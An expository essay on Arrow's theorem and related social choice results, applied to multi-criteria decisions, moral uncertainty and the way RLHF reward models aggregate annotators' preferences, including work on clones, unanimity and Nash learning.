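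He proposes to define the best candidate as the one with the highest total utility and ask how often each rule elects that candidate. In his models, the best candidate wins more often when people vote strategically, under every common rule he has studied. Candidates with broad support attract more strategic votes than those with passionate supporters and many enemies, so strategic voting lets people express how strongly they feel. If this is right, Riker can't assume that undetected strategic voting makes a result less representative.

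Comparing utilities between people is less of a problem here than in a real election, because Lehtinen can use the same comparison to test every rule. But his results depend on what the models assume about voters' information and behaviour. He also takes it as obvious that the best candidate is the one with the highest total utility, which anyone who gives priority to the worst off would deny. Even if every rule can violate a condition, some may violate it much more often than others.

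### A paradox or a warning about lost information?

Fleurbaey and Mongin write that if welfare economics had an official date of death, it would be 1976–79, when most social choice theorists accepted the conclusion of Parks, Kemp and Ng. Pearce argues that treating Arrow's theorem as a paradox persuaded many economists that theoretical work on social welfare was a dead end. He cites Anthony Atkinson's 2009 complaint that welfare economics had "largely disappeared from the mainstream", and a popular textbook that calls the theorem "deep and disturbing".

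The theorem probably contributed to this decline, but textbooks and complaints are weak evidence of how much. Robbins had attacked comparisons of utility almost twenty years before Arrow's result, and Sen describes the mood as already gloomy when Arrow added to it. Pearce himself traces the trouble to logical positivism, the view that statements are meaningless if observation cannot verify them.

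Pearce reads the theorem as a warning against discarding information. He credits Piotr Dworczak with an example based on the judgement of Solomon, in which two women each claim to be a baby's mother. The king can give the baby to woman 1, give it to woman 2 or cut it in half. Each woman most wants the baby herself. If woman 1 would rather lose the baby than see it cut in half, and woman 2 would rather see it cut in half than lose it, Solomon gives it to woman 1. If their attitudes are reversed, he gives it to woman 2. IIA forbids this, because each woman ranks the first two options the same way in both cases. But Solomon's method relies on the false mother not knowing how he will use her answer.

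Pearce generalizes the idea to an observer who treats people's rankings as evidence of what each option would be like for them. This observer can rank the options in every profile, respect unanimity and treat everyone alike. By Arrow's theorem, the observer must then violate IIA, and Pearce concludes that the information IIA excludes is always valuable.

This is a good reply to economists who thought Arrow had proved coherent social judgments impossible. It is less effective against Riker, because two such observers may disagree about what a ranking reveals. They could then reach different judgments from the same profile, and the rankings alone would not show which was right.

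## Do the theorems apply to conflicting aims within one agent?

Someone choosing between three jobs may rank them differently by salary, interest and location. If we treat each criterion as a voter, combining these rankings into one is Arrow's problem within a single person. Weak Pareto looks even safer here than in politics, since a job that is better in every way that matters is surely better overall. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem hardly matters here, because it concerns strategic voting and criteria are not agents. It is less clear whether Arrow's other conditions still make sense.

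### Three marriage partners

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) looked for Condorcet's cycle in individuals' choices. He described three hypothetical marriage partners to 62 college students. The partners ranked x, y, z in intelligence; y, z, x in looks; and z, x, y in wealth. The students compared two partners at a time, on separate occasions, and could not declare a tie. Seventeen of them chose x over y, y over z and z over x.

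May argued that these students picked whichever partner was better in two of the three respects, which amounts to a majority vote among the attributes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he read Arrow's theorem as a reason to expect such cycles whenever criteria conflict.

Finding 17 cycles is weak evidence by itself, because about 15 or 16 students would have produced a cycle if they had all tossed a coin for each pair. But about half of those cycles would have run the other way, and all 17 of May's ran in the direction he predicted. Still, each student chose only once per pair, so the results can't distinguish a settled cyclic preference from wavering. In a later experiment, *Transitive Mate Preferences*, participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential romantic partners. Four models with transitive preferences explained their choices better overall than four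 models that allowed cycles.

Arrow's theorem doesn't predict that people will choose in cycles, and 45 of May's students did not. A student can avoid cycles by always going by wealth, which makes wealth a dictator in Arrow's sense, or by weighing a large difference in looks against a small difference in wealth, which takes more information than rankings contain.

### Can a value change its mind?

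The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that Arrow's theorem does not apply to conflicts between moral values. Suppose a doctor can tell a patient the whole truth, part of it or a comforting lie. By the standard of honesty, these options can only be ranked in that order. Unlike a voter, a value cannot, in Hurley's phrase, "change its mind". A rule for weighing honesty against kindness therefore never has to handle a profile in which the lie ranks highest for honesty. Unrestricted domain is the wrong requirement for such a rule, and Arrow's proof doesn't work without profiles that rank the same options differently.

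Philosophers of science later had the same argument about choosing between theories. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn held that there is no neutral algorithm for this choice, because reasonable scientists can give different weights to accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. On this view, too many algorithms are acceptable. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, pointed out that if Arrow's conditions apply to these criteria, no algorithm is acceptable, which is a much worse problem for the rationality of science.

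Okasha thought all the conditions were reasonable. An empiricist might object to non-dictatorship and let fit with the data decide, using simplicity only to break ties. But data contain errors, and a theory complicated enough to fit every error will often predict new data badly.

Okasha preferred Sen's way out, which is to use more information than rankings. A Bayesian, for example, multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability it gives to the evidence. If these are 0.6 and 0.1 for one theory and 0.2 and 0.4 for another, the second wins by 0.08 to 0.06. This is the product rule described earlier for utilities with a natural zero, which probabilities also have. Okasha accepted that simplicity and fruitfulness often can't be measured so well.

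Morreau's *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (2013) made Hurley's objection precise. New data can change which theory fits best, but nothing can change which of two given theories is simpler. The paper's small model of science has seven theories and two criteria, fit and simplicity. An unrestricted domain would contain more than 2.2 billion profiles, but the model's possible data produce at most 511.

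Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, concedes the point about unrestricted domain but not the conclusion, because Arrow's other conditions also conflict on many smaller domains. He reports a partial answer from John Weymark for two criteria that never produce ties, one of which has a fixed ranking. Some rules then meet the other conditions, but among any three theories there is a pair whose order one criterion always decides. For example, one such rule for three theories has no dictator, but it ranks the least simple theory last, however well it fits, and ranks the other two by fit.

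### When different options take the place of different profiles

Morreau also warned that the impossibility can still arise because scientists make many choices between theories. Simplicity can't reverse its ranking of two given theories, but it can rank another pair the other way. He calls a domain *rich* if every pattern of rankings over three options turns up somewhere, perhaps with different theories each time. In a result related to the single-profile theorems, he proved that on a rich domain, any rule that satisfies weak Pareto and neutrality (treating two pairs of theories alike whenever the criteria rank them alike) must have a dictator. Twelve theories and 52 possible sets of data are enough to make a domain in his model rich. He leaves open whether real science is rich in this sense.

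This limits anyone who wants one principled rule for many decisions. Morreau notes that fit and simplicity may reasonably carry different weights in ecology and in physics, but that within one field we might expect consistency. But consistency doesn't require neutrality. A doctor can weigh honesty against kindness the same way every time and still lie about a colleague's haircut but not about a cancer. In both cases the truth ranks first on honesty and the lie ranks first on kindness. The decisions differ because the amounts at stake differ, which a neutral rule can't take into account.

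Grades are one way to record amounts roughly. In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) keeps a form of unrestricted domain on the practical ground that scientists want one rule for many situations. He avoids the impossibility by having them grade theories on each criterion. He imagines an astronomer around 1600 who grades Ptolemy's theory good for accuracy, good for consistency and fair for simplicity, and Copernicus's theory good, bad and very good. Both medians are good, and majority judgment breaks the tie for Ptolemy, whose other grades are closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus wins, so the method doesn't resolve the disagreement about weights that Kuhn described. It also assumes that "good" for simplicity is worth as much as "good" for accuracy, which raises the problem of interpersonal comparison again, with criteria in place of people.

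### Voting among moral theories

Some agents may have only rankings to work with. A person unsure which moral theory is true might want to weight each theory by their *credence* in it, the probability they assign to its being true. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend averaging how strongly each theory favours an option, weighted by credence, when the theories provide amounts that can be compared with one another. But Kant's ethics, as they read it, ranks murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help someone, without specifying which gap is larger. For theories of this kind they recommend a Borda count, which MacAskill had proposed in 2016.

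In one of their examples, a judge is confident that a defendant is innocent but knows that an acquittal will cause a deadly riot. The judge has 35% credence in a theory that ranks the options, from best to worst, as convict, retry, acquit; 34% in one that ranks them retry, acquit, convict; and 31% in one that ranks them acquit, retry, convict. A judge who follows the most probable theory will convict. If each theory instead gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, multiplied by its percentage credence, a retrial gets 134 points, acquittal 96 and conviction 70.

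A retrial is also the Condorcet winner, so this case doesn't favour Borda over Condorcet methods. The argument for Borda is that increasing one's credence in a theory should never make the result worse according to that theory. Increasing credence is like adding voters who share the theory's ranking, and Moulin's theorem shows that under any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, adding voters can produce a result those voters like less. In the interview *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill calls this the key reason for choosing Borda. The usual complaint that Borda rewards strategic voting doesn't apply here, because the person already knows how each theory ranks the options.

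But adding a near-copy of one option can still change the Borda winner, which is the method's other weakness. If you have promised to visit your mother but could help at a food bank instead, the winner may depend on whether you treat going to the food bank by bus and going by taxi as one option or two.

MacAskill's remedy is to measure the size of each option, so that splitting one doesn't give it more influence. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, doubts that there is a natural way to do this. He also objects that Borda gives theories a numerical scale they don't have, since it treats every step in a ranking as equally large. He prefers the *uncovered set*, which excludes an option only if some rival beats that option and everything that option beats. This often gives less guidance than Borda. In a three-way cycle, for example, it excludes nothing.

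Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* shows that Borda and several other methods that avoid comparing amounts across theories can recommend a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than the opposite series. Suppose there are three equally credible theories and three yes-or-no decisions. Each "yes" is slightly better according to two theories and much worse according to the third, and the third is a different theory each time. With two options Borda is just majority rule, so it selects "yes" all three times. According to every theory, the result is two small gains and one large loss, which is worse than three "no" choices. This seems to me the most serious of the objections, because no relabelling of the options removes it.

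### A committee with vetoes

An agent can also leave some options unranked. Suppose Ann can't say whether a job by the sea is better or worse than a job in the city. She isn't indifferent between them, because adding £100 to the city salary doesn't make her prefer the city job, even though she prefers that job with the extra £100 to the same job without it.

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth proposed modelling such an agent as a committee. Each member has a complete ranking, and the agent swaps one option for another only if no member objects. Ann needs two members. One ranks the sea job first, then the city job with the bonus, then the city job without it. The other ranks the sea job last and also prefers the city job with the bonus. They agree only that the city job is better with the bonus, which is Ann's only preference. Any transitive but incomplete preferences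 over a finite list of options can be modelled by a committee of all the complete rankings that agree with them.

The vetoes prevent a series of trades from leaving Ann worse off. If she swapped freely between jobs she can't rank, she could give up the city job with the bonus for the sea job, then give up the sea job for the city job without the bonus. The committee blocks the first swap. The drawback is that she keeps whichever job she already has, so her choice depends on which job she starts with.

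In Arrow's terms, the committee is an oligarchy that includes every member. It respects unanimity, satisfies IIA and has no dictator, but it gives up completeness. It can also miss gains that its members could expect from agreeing in advance. For example, the committee might face one of two equally likely offers. One would leave the first member 10 better off and the second 1 worse off, and the other would do the reverse. The committee vetoes whichever offer arrives, but if the members had agreed beforehand to accept either, each could have expected to gain 4.5.

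Wentworth and David Lorell made this point against the committee model in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). A committee that makes every such agreement ends up maximizing a weighted sum of its members' utilities, much as in Harsanyi's theorem. This gives an agent a reason to complete its preferences, but only if it can foresee the offers and bind itself to the agreement.

### Should an AI have a single objective?

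The computer scientist Peter Eckersley drew a practical conclusion from impossibility theorems in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018). He argued that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in the strict sense, one that ranks every pair of outcomes. His main evidence was not Arrow's theorem but results in population ethics, which compares outcomes containing different numbers of people. A simple case shows the kind of conflict involved:

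- P: 100 people have a welfare of 80 each.
- Q: the same 100 people have 90 each, and another 9,900 people have 1 each.
- R: all 10,000 people have 2 each.

Q seems better than P, because it benefits everyone in P and adds people whose lives are worth living. R seems better than Q, because welfare in R is equal and the total is higher. Yet many people think P is better than R, in which every life is barely worth living. No ranking is consistent with all three judgments.

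Eckersley suggested giving the system either a partial ordering, which leaves some outcomes unranked, or a probability distribution over complete rankings. He showed that an impossibility theorem then becomes a theorem about how much uncertainty is needed. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the three judgments above, so the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 1. The system must therefore give at least one judgment a probability of at most two thirds.

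The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that completeness is the premise to drop. A designer could keep a complete ranking and reject one of the three judgments, as philosophers who accept that R is better than P do. A partial ordering doesn't preserve all three judgments either. If it leaves P and R unranked, it gives up the judgment that P is better, though it doesn't rank R above P. That is a gain for someone who thinks leaving them unranked is a smaller mistake than ranking R higher.

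A system that is uncertain about its objective still faces the conflict when it has to act. If each possible objective assigns numbers to outcomes and the system maximizes their probability-weighted average, that average is itself a single objective, so it must violate one of the judgments. Suppose the system instead gives a probability of one third to each of the rankings R, Q, P; Q, P, R; and P, R, Q, and chooses from each pair the option more likely to be ranked higher. It then accepts all three judgments, each with a probability of two thirds, and its choices form Condorcet's cycle.

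Safety may be a better argument for Eckersley's proposal. A system that leaves some outcomes unranked could stop and ask a person before choosing between them, and Eckersley conjectured a link between uncertain objectives and avoiding severe unintended consequences. This argument would hold even if all our ethical judgments were consistent, and it needs evidence about how such systems behave, which an impossibility theorem can't provide.

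## Which voting rule does AI training on human feedback apply?

Developers often give language models something close to the single objective that Eckersley warned against, and they build that objective from many people's judgments. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A model that can already write fluent text produces two responses to the same prompt, and a human annotator picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a *reward model*, a function that gives each response a numerical score. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses with high scores.

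If annotators want the same thing and only make occasional mistakes, the reward model estimates what they want. If they want different things, it has to combine their preferences into one ranking, so the developer has in effect chosen a voting rule, perhaps without noticing.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that an annotator's chance of choosing response y over response z depends only on the difference between their scores, r(y) and r(z):

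probability of choosing y = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

If the developer has unlimited data, compares every pair of responses equally often, and lets each response have any score, the scores rank the responses exactly as Borda's system would. To see why, suppose we raise the score of one response, y, slightly. The fit improves for each rival that y beats more often than the model predicts and worsens for each rival that y beats less often than predicted, in proportion to the gap between the actual and predicted shares of wins. At the best fit these effects cancel out, because otherwise we could improve the fit by moving y's score up or down. So each response's *average* predicted share of wins equals its average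 actual share.

Now suppose y has a higher score than z. The model predicts that y will win a larger share than z against every other response, and that y will beat z. So y's average predicted share is higher than z's, and so is its average actual share, which is the Borda score expressed as a proportion.

Halpern and colleagues trace the main step of this proof to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work on it long predates language models. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) stated the result for RLHF. Developers often add a small penalty for large scores, which keeps the scores finite when one response always loses. The penalty doesn't change the ranking.

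### A majority that loses

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the same proportions as in the earlier five-voter election. The table shows how often each response wins and the best-fitting scores with A's score set to 0.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
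| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

B gets the highest score, although 60% prefer A to B. With these scores, the model predicts that A will beat B only 42% of the time. It also predicts that A will beat C 78% of the time, which is too high, and the two errors cancel out in A's average win rate.

As in the five-voter election, A would have ranked first if the developer had left out C. A would also have ranked first if the 40% had ranked C last instead of second, so the reward model violates IIA. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the reward model also gives annotators a reason to lie. If more than a third of A's supporters had falsely said they preferred C to B, A would have ranked first.

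Small differences in score can have large effects in the final stage of training. In the usual form of RLHF, if this stage worked perfectly, it would multiply each response's original probability by e^(βr) and rescale the results to add up to 1. Here r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the three responses were equally likely at first and β is 10, the language model would give B about 95% of the time.

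The developer may prefer this result. Borda's system favours responses that most people find acceptable, which can help when annotators are divided, though Halpern and colleagues note the common complaint that it rewards blandness.

Many developers apply a different rule by recording only the majority's choice for each pair. The same proof applies, but each response now wins either all or none of its comparisons with a given rival, so the scores follow *Copeland's rule*, which ranks options by how many rivals each beats in a majority vote. In the example, A beats two rivals, B one and C none, so A ranks first. Copeland's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, but it also violates IIA. With Condorcet's three voters it declares a three-way tie, and if the second voter moves C from second place to last, A ranks above B.

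### Counting the same answer several times

A Borda score is an average over whichever responses the developer compared. Language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words, and these near-duplicates can change the ranking.

Suppose the 60–40 example includes four versions of A that differ only in wording, and annotators comparing two of them choose at random. Each version of A now wins 54% of its comparisons on average, while B wins 52%. A overtakes B only because the language model produced A in four wordings.

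Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard reward training has this weakness, and they propose a correction. They weight each response by the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the data. The four versions of A then share roughly the weight that one would have had, and B ranks first again. With these weights, adding a near-duplicate can barely change any score, provided that people's preferences differ only slightly between similar responses. In a small test, language models wrote answers to a single prompt and acted as the annotators. Adding near-copies changed the standard reward model's scores much more than the weighted model's.

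The remedy depends on how the developer measures the distance between responses. "Take the tablets with alcohol" and "Never take the tablets with alcohol" are close in wording, but a reward model should not treat them as copies.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

When every response can be scored independently, the Borda ranking respects unanimity. But a working reward model must also score responses that nobody has judged, so it calculates each score from features of the response. Changing one score therefore changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that a *linear* reward model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, can rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the second.

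Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this can happen with an example that needs only one annotator. Suppose the features are detail and accuracy, and the annotator cares twice as much about accuracy. There are three responses:

- X has 1 for detail and 0 for accuracy.
- Y has 0 for both.
- Z has −0.01 for detail and 0.01 for accuracy.

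The annotator ranks them X, Z, Y. Suppose the weights can't be too large, say because their squares must add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve X, and both depend almost entirely on detail. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on detail, which places Y above Z.

Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget. Disagreement among several annotators can limit the weights by itself, because large weights would make the model's predictions about disputed pairs overconfident. In Ge and colleagues' proof, a majority and a minority hold opposite views on most pairs, and these disputes determine the weights. The resulting weights rank two very similar responses in the opposite order from the one everyone prefers. Ge and colleagues also show that using majority labels doesn't solve the problem, because any linear rule based only on majority verdicts must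 sometimes reverse a unanimous preference.

More flexible reward models can fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width, with suitable limits on their parameters. For polynomials of degree d, their counterexample uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A more flexible model can handle a larger set of responses correctly, but there is no limit to the number of responses a language model might produce. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the networks behind today's language models. These proofs do not show how often such reversals happen in practice.

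Hollender and Kraiczy argue that this failure matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, than when they are a large group of annotators, who rarely agree unanimously. A response that is worse by every principle could then get the higher score.

### Enforcing unanimity

Ge and colleagues' own solution builds a ranking from the top down. For each place, it considers the responses that some set of weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins against other responses. The method requires a set of weights that respects all the unanimous preferences at once. Such weights exist if each annotator's own ranking comes from a linear score, which is a strong assumption.

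Hollender and Kraiczy keep ordinary training and change the data instead. Each comparison has a direction (how the two responses differ) and a length (how much they differ). In the example with one annotator, the comparison of X with Y is about 70 times as long as that of Y with Z, so it affects the fit much more. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if all comparisons have the same length and their directions are spread evenly, ordinary training of a linear reward model never reverses a unanimous preference, even on pairs outside the data. Equalizing the lengths is easy, but spreading the directions evenly may require new data.

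The reward model's ranking can still differ from a majority's, even when some linear score would match every majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. If 51% of annotators share one set of weights and 49% share another, matching every majority means ignoring the 49% completely.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, make no assumptions about the annotators or the data. They add a correction to each response's linear score and look for the smallest corrections that make the scores respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. New responses have no corrections, so the practical version of the method drops them and chooses weights for the linear score that reverse fewer pairs.

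They tested this on data from groups of five people who each ranked four AI-written statements. Standard linear Bradley–Terry training reversed 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of other majority preferences, while their method reversed 0.4% and 1.7%. The results imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, so agreement is common enough to matter in groups this small. However, the error rates are for the same statements used to fit the models, so they don't show how well the method would work on new ones. Some of the improvement on majority preferences also arises because Bradley–Terry training doesn't aim to follow majorities.

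### What comparisons leave out

Borda scores measure how often people prefer a response, not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore gives a low score to responses that mention the grants, and the chatbot learns to leave them out. Most students get slightly better advice, but poorer students lose information they may need to afford college.

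Suppose leaving out the grants is better by 1 unit of utility for 80% of students, while mentioning them is better by 10 for the other 20%. On average, mentioning them is better by 1.2. If the 20% would gain only 1 unit, leaving the grants out would be better by 0.6. But if everyone always chooses the response they prefer, the comparisons are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only comparisons can distinguish them.

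One might hope to learn how much annotators care from how consistently they choose, since the Bradley–Terry model assumes that people are less consistent when they care less. But this information can disappear when developers pool the data. Consider two populations:

- In the first, everyone values x 0.41 more than y, and so chooses x 60% of the time.
- In the second, 80% value x 1.1 more than y and choose it 75% of the time, while 20% value y 10 more than x and almost never choose x.

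Overall, x wins 60% of comparisons in each population, but average utility is higher for x in the first and for y in the second.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited data, any method's estimate of average utility can be arbitrarily far off. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the correct order of responses by average utility. They also show that reward training can get this order wrong even when a majority agrees with the correct order on every pair. In the earlier example, suppose the 60% give A, B and C utilities of 10, 1 and 0, while the 40% give them 0, 2 and 1. Average utility and majority voting both rank the responses A, B, C, but the reward model ranks B first.

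Siththaranjan and colleagues show, however, that the order is correct if people's utilities differ from the average only by random variation that is independent and follows the same pattern for every response. That may describe careless mistakes, but not the disagreement over Pell Grants. All these results also assume that utilities can be compared between people.

The same loss of information can occur when developers combine different goals. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer higher for 4% of the prompts, while one trained on all the judgments did so for 25%. But the model trained only on harmlessness did no better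 than chance at identifying the more helpful of two ordinary answers.

### Does Arrow's theorem rule out alignment with everyone?

Mishra (2023) uses the theorems of Arrow and Sen to argue in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) also cite Arrow's theorem in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, where they write that no coherent definition of society's best interest can be "fair, consistent, and non-dictatorial".

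Arrow's theorem shows only that five conditions conflict, so the argument works only if AI training has to meet all five.

| Condition | Does reward training meet it? | Must AI training meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Yes | Probably, if it covers all topics |
| Social ordering | Yes | No |
| Weak Pareto | Yes with free scores, not always otherwise | It should |
| Non-dictatorship | Yes | Yes |
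| IIA | No | No |

Mishra's statement of Arrow's theorem leaves out unrestricted domain, which the theorem needs. The condition is reasonable here because developers can't know in advance what annotators will think about every prompt. Annotators' preferences may be single-peaked on questions such as how long an answer should be, but we can't expect this on every topic.

Numerical scores always form a ranking, so they satisfy social ordering, but they can't reproduce a majority cycle. With Condorcet's three voters, each response beats the next by two votes to one. To match this, each score would have to be 0.69 higher than the next all the way round the cycle. That is impossible, so the best fit gives all three responses the same score.

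Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, point out that a reward model with more features can distinguish more responses, so the preferences it has to fit may contain more cycles. In some of their experiments, a medium number of features gave the best fit. But with unlimited data and a free choice of scoring function, extra features can't make the best possible fit worse, because the model can give them no weight. In any case, a language model can produce responses without a complete ranking of them.

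The argument fails mainly because it assumes IIA. Mishra presents IIA as a condition that any reasonable voting rule should satisfy, but the published arguments for it are weak, and reward training already violates it. When the reward model can give each response any score, training meets the other four conditions and treats all annotators equally. Violating IIA does make the result depend on which responses the developer compares, and it lets annotators gain by lying. These problems are reasons to choose and weight the responses carefully, but they don't make alignment impossible.

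Mishra also describes the result as showing that there is no *unique* voting rule for aligning AI democratically. That is a different claim. There is no unique rule because many rules remain once we drop one of Arrow's conditions.

Mishra uses Sen's theorem to argue that democratic training can respect the private preferences of at most one person. Mishra's example of a private preference is a student not wanting a classroom chatbot to use language the student considers racist. But Sen's theorem shows only that respecting two people's private preferences sometimes conflicts with unanimity. If a chatbot can answer each student differently, a conflict arises only when students also care about what it tells the others. A developer could ignore those meddlesome preferences, but would then sometimes violate weak Pareto.

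Mishra's worked example doesn't contain a conflict either. Two annotators rank the statements that a political party is fascist, that it is not, and that the matter is complicated. The first ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the second ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra gives the second annotator the final say between "complicated" and each of the other two statements, which produces that annotator's own ranking. This ranking has no cycle and respects the only preference the two annotators share, for "complicated" over "fascist". Sen's theorem concerns rules that give at least two people a final say, and here only the second annotator has one.

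If everyone must get the same answer and people want different ones, somebody will be disappointed, but we don't need Arrow's theorem to know that. Sornette and colleagues are right that humanity has no agreed objective, but that doesn't make every definition of the common good incoherent or unfair. For example, if differences in utility can be compared between people, total utility is a coherent definition that treats everyone equally, though people may reject it for other reasons.

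One of Mishra's practical proposals is that developers publish the voting rule they use, for example in the document that describes a model to its users. This proposal doesn't depend on the impossibility argument. In the 60–40 example, training on individual choices teaches the language model to prefer B, while training on majority labels teaches it to prefer A. Unless developers disclose the rule, users can't easily find out which one shaped the answers they receive.

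## Which ways around the theorems are open to AI designers?

A developer who dislikes the Borda-like ranking that standard reward training produces has much the same alternatives as any other group. It can use a lottery, collect more information, rely on structure in people's preferences or pay for honest reports. It can also give different people different answers, which elections rarely allow. Commercial chatbots already do this to some extent. Most of the results on these alternatives are theorems about simplified models, and the experiments mostly reuse existing data.

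### Training towards a lottery

A language model is already a kind of lottery, because it can respond to the same prompt in different ways. *Nash learning from human feedback* uses this to train a model, without scoring each response, so that people prefer its responses to those of any rival model at least half the time, on average. In practice, as Halpern and colleagues explain, the model trains against versions of itself. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, perfect training would produce a maximal lottery. In the earlier 60–40 example, the model would always give A, the Condorcet winner, while standard training favours B. With Condorcet's three voters, the model trained by Nash learning would give each response a third of the time.

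*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares training methods by their *distortion*. This is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could give people to the average utility the trained model gives them. With a distortion of 2, people might get only half the average utility that was possible.

Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and can be compared between people, and that each annotator follows a personal Bradley–Terry model. This model replaces the difference in scores with the difference in the annotator's own utilities, multiplied by a number η that measures how sharply choices follow utility. If η is 0, everyone chooses at random. If η is 4.6, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the worse one 1% of the time.

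Some loss is unavoidable if each annotator makes only one comparison. Suppose η is 4.6 and there are many possible responses. About 2.3% of people value response A at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The small group nearly always chooses A, and the large group chooses against it slightly more often than not. These effects cancel out, so every comparison between two responses splits 50–50. No method can then tell which response is A, even though A has an average utility of 0.023 and each of the others averages just under 0.01.

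The ratio between those averages is about 2.34. In general, no method based on single comparisons can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

which is close to η/2 when η is large. Nash learning achieves exactly this bound. To see why, take η = 4.6 again. If two responses differ by d in utility, a person chooses the better one with a probability between 0.5 + 0.49d and 0.5 + 1.15d. So someone who values the trained model's response at u and a rival's at v prefers the trained model's with a probability of at most 0.5 + 1.15u − 0.49v. Nash learning wins at least half its comparisons with the best possible model. Averaging over everyone, 1.15 times its average utility must therefore be at least 0.49 times the best possible average, which limits the distortion to about 2.34.

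For standard training, Gölz and colleagues prove only a lower and an upper bound on the distortion. The lower bound is about η when η is large. The upper bound is the square of the bound for Nash learning, or about 5.5 when η is 4.6.

These are worst cases, and a ratio can make a small loss look large. In the example, failing to choose A lowers people's utility by an average of 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Like the Nash product, the ratio also depends on utility having a natural zero.

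### When the model can't change much

Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour, which makes the gap between the two methods much larger. Suppose 96% of people value responses A, B and C at 0.2, 0 and 1, while the other 4% value B at 1 and the others at 0. With η at 4.6, B wins 4.9% of its comparisons with C, and A wins 4.4%. Standard training therefore scores B above A if nearly all the data are comparisons with C.

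That wouldn't matter if the model could always give C, but it does if the original model almost never gives C and the limit on changes lets the model choose freely only between A and B. Standard training then favours B, whose average utility is 0.04, over A, whose average utility is 0.19. Nash learning compares A and B directly and favours A, which people prefer to B 69% of the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove that under such a limit the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with η, and that it has no bound if the developer selects the pairs for comparison in certain ways. Nash learning keeps its bound under any limit and any selection of pairs. The selection of pairs is also a concern for Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' comparisons. It compares new and highly ranked models more often than others, which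 could distort the ranking. These results show what can happen but not how often it does. Nash learning also remains sensitive to wording, because adding an arbitrarily close copy of a response can change the lottery.

### Lotteries that everyone accepts

A lottery can also help when several people each have a veto. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, consider stakeholders who each require a minimum expected utility before they approve an AI system. In one of their examples there are three possible systems:

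| | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 | Stakeholder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility from system 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Utility from system 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Utility from system 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Minimum required | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Each system on its own is unacceptable to at least one stakeholder. But if the developer sends 25% of requests to system 1, 60% to system 2 and 15% to system 3, the stakeholders get 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, and they all accept. The researchers' algorithms use only yes-or-no questions to find such a mixture or prove that none exists. No mixture works if, for example, two stakeholders each insist that their own system handle at least 60% of requests.

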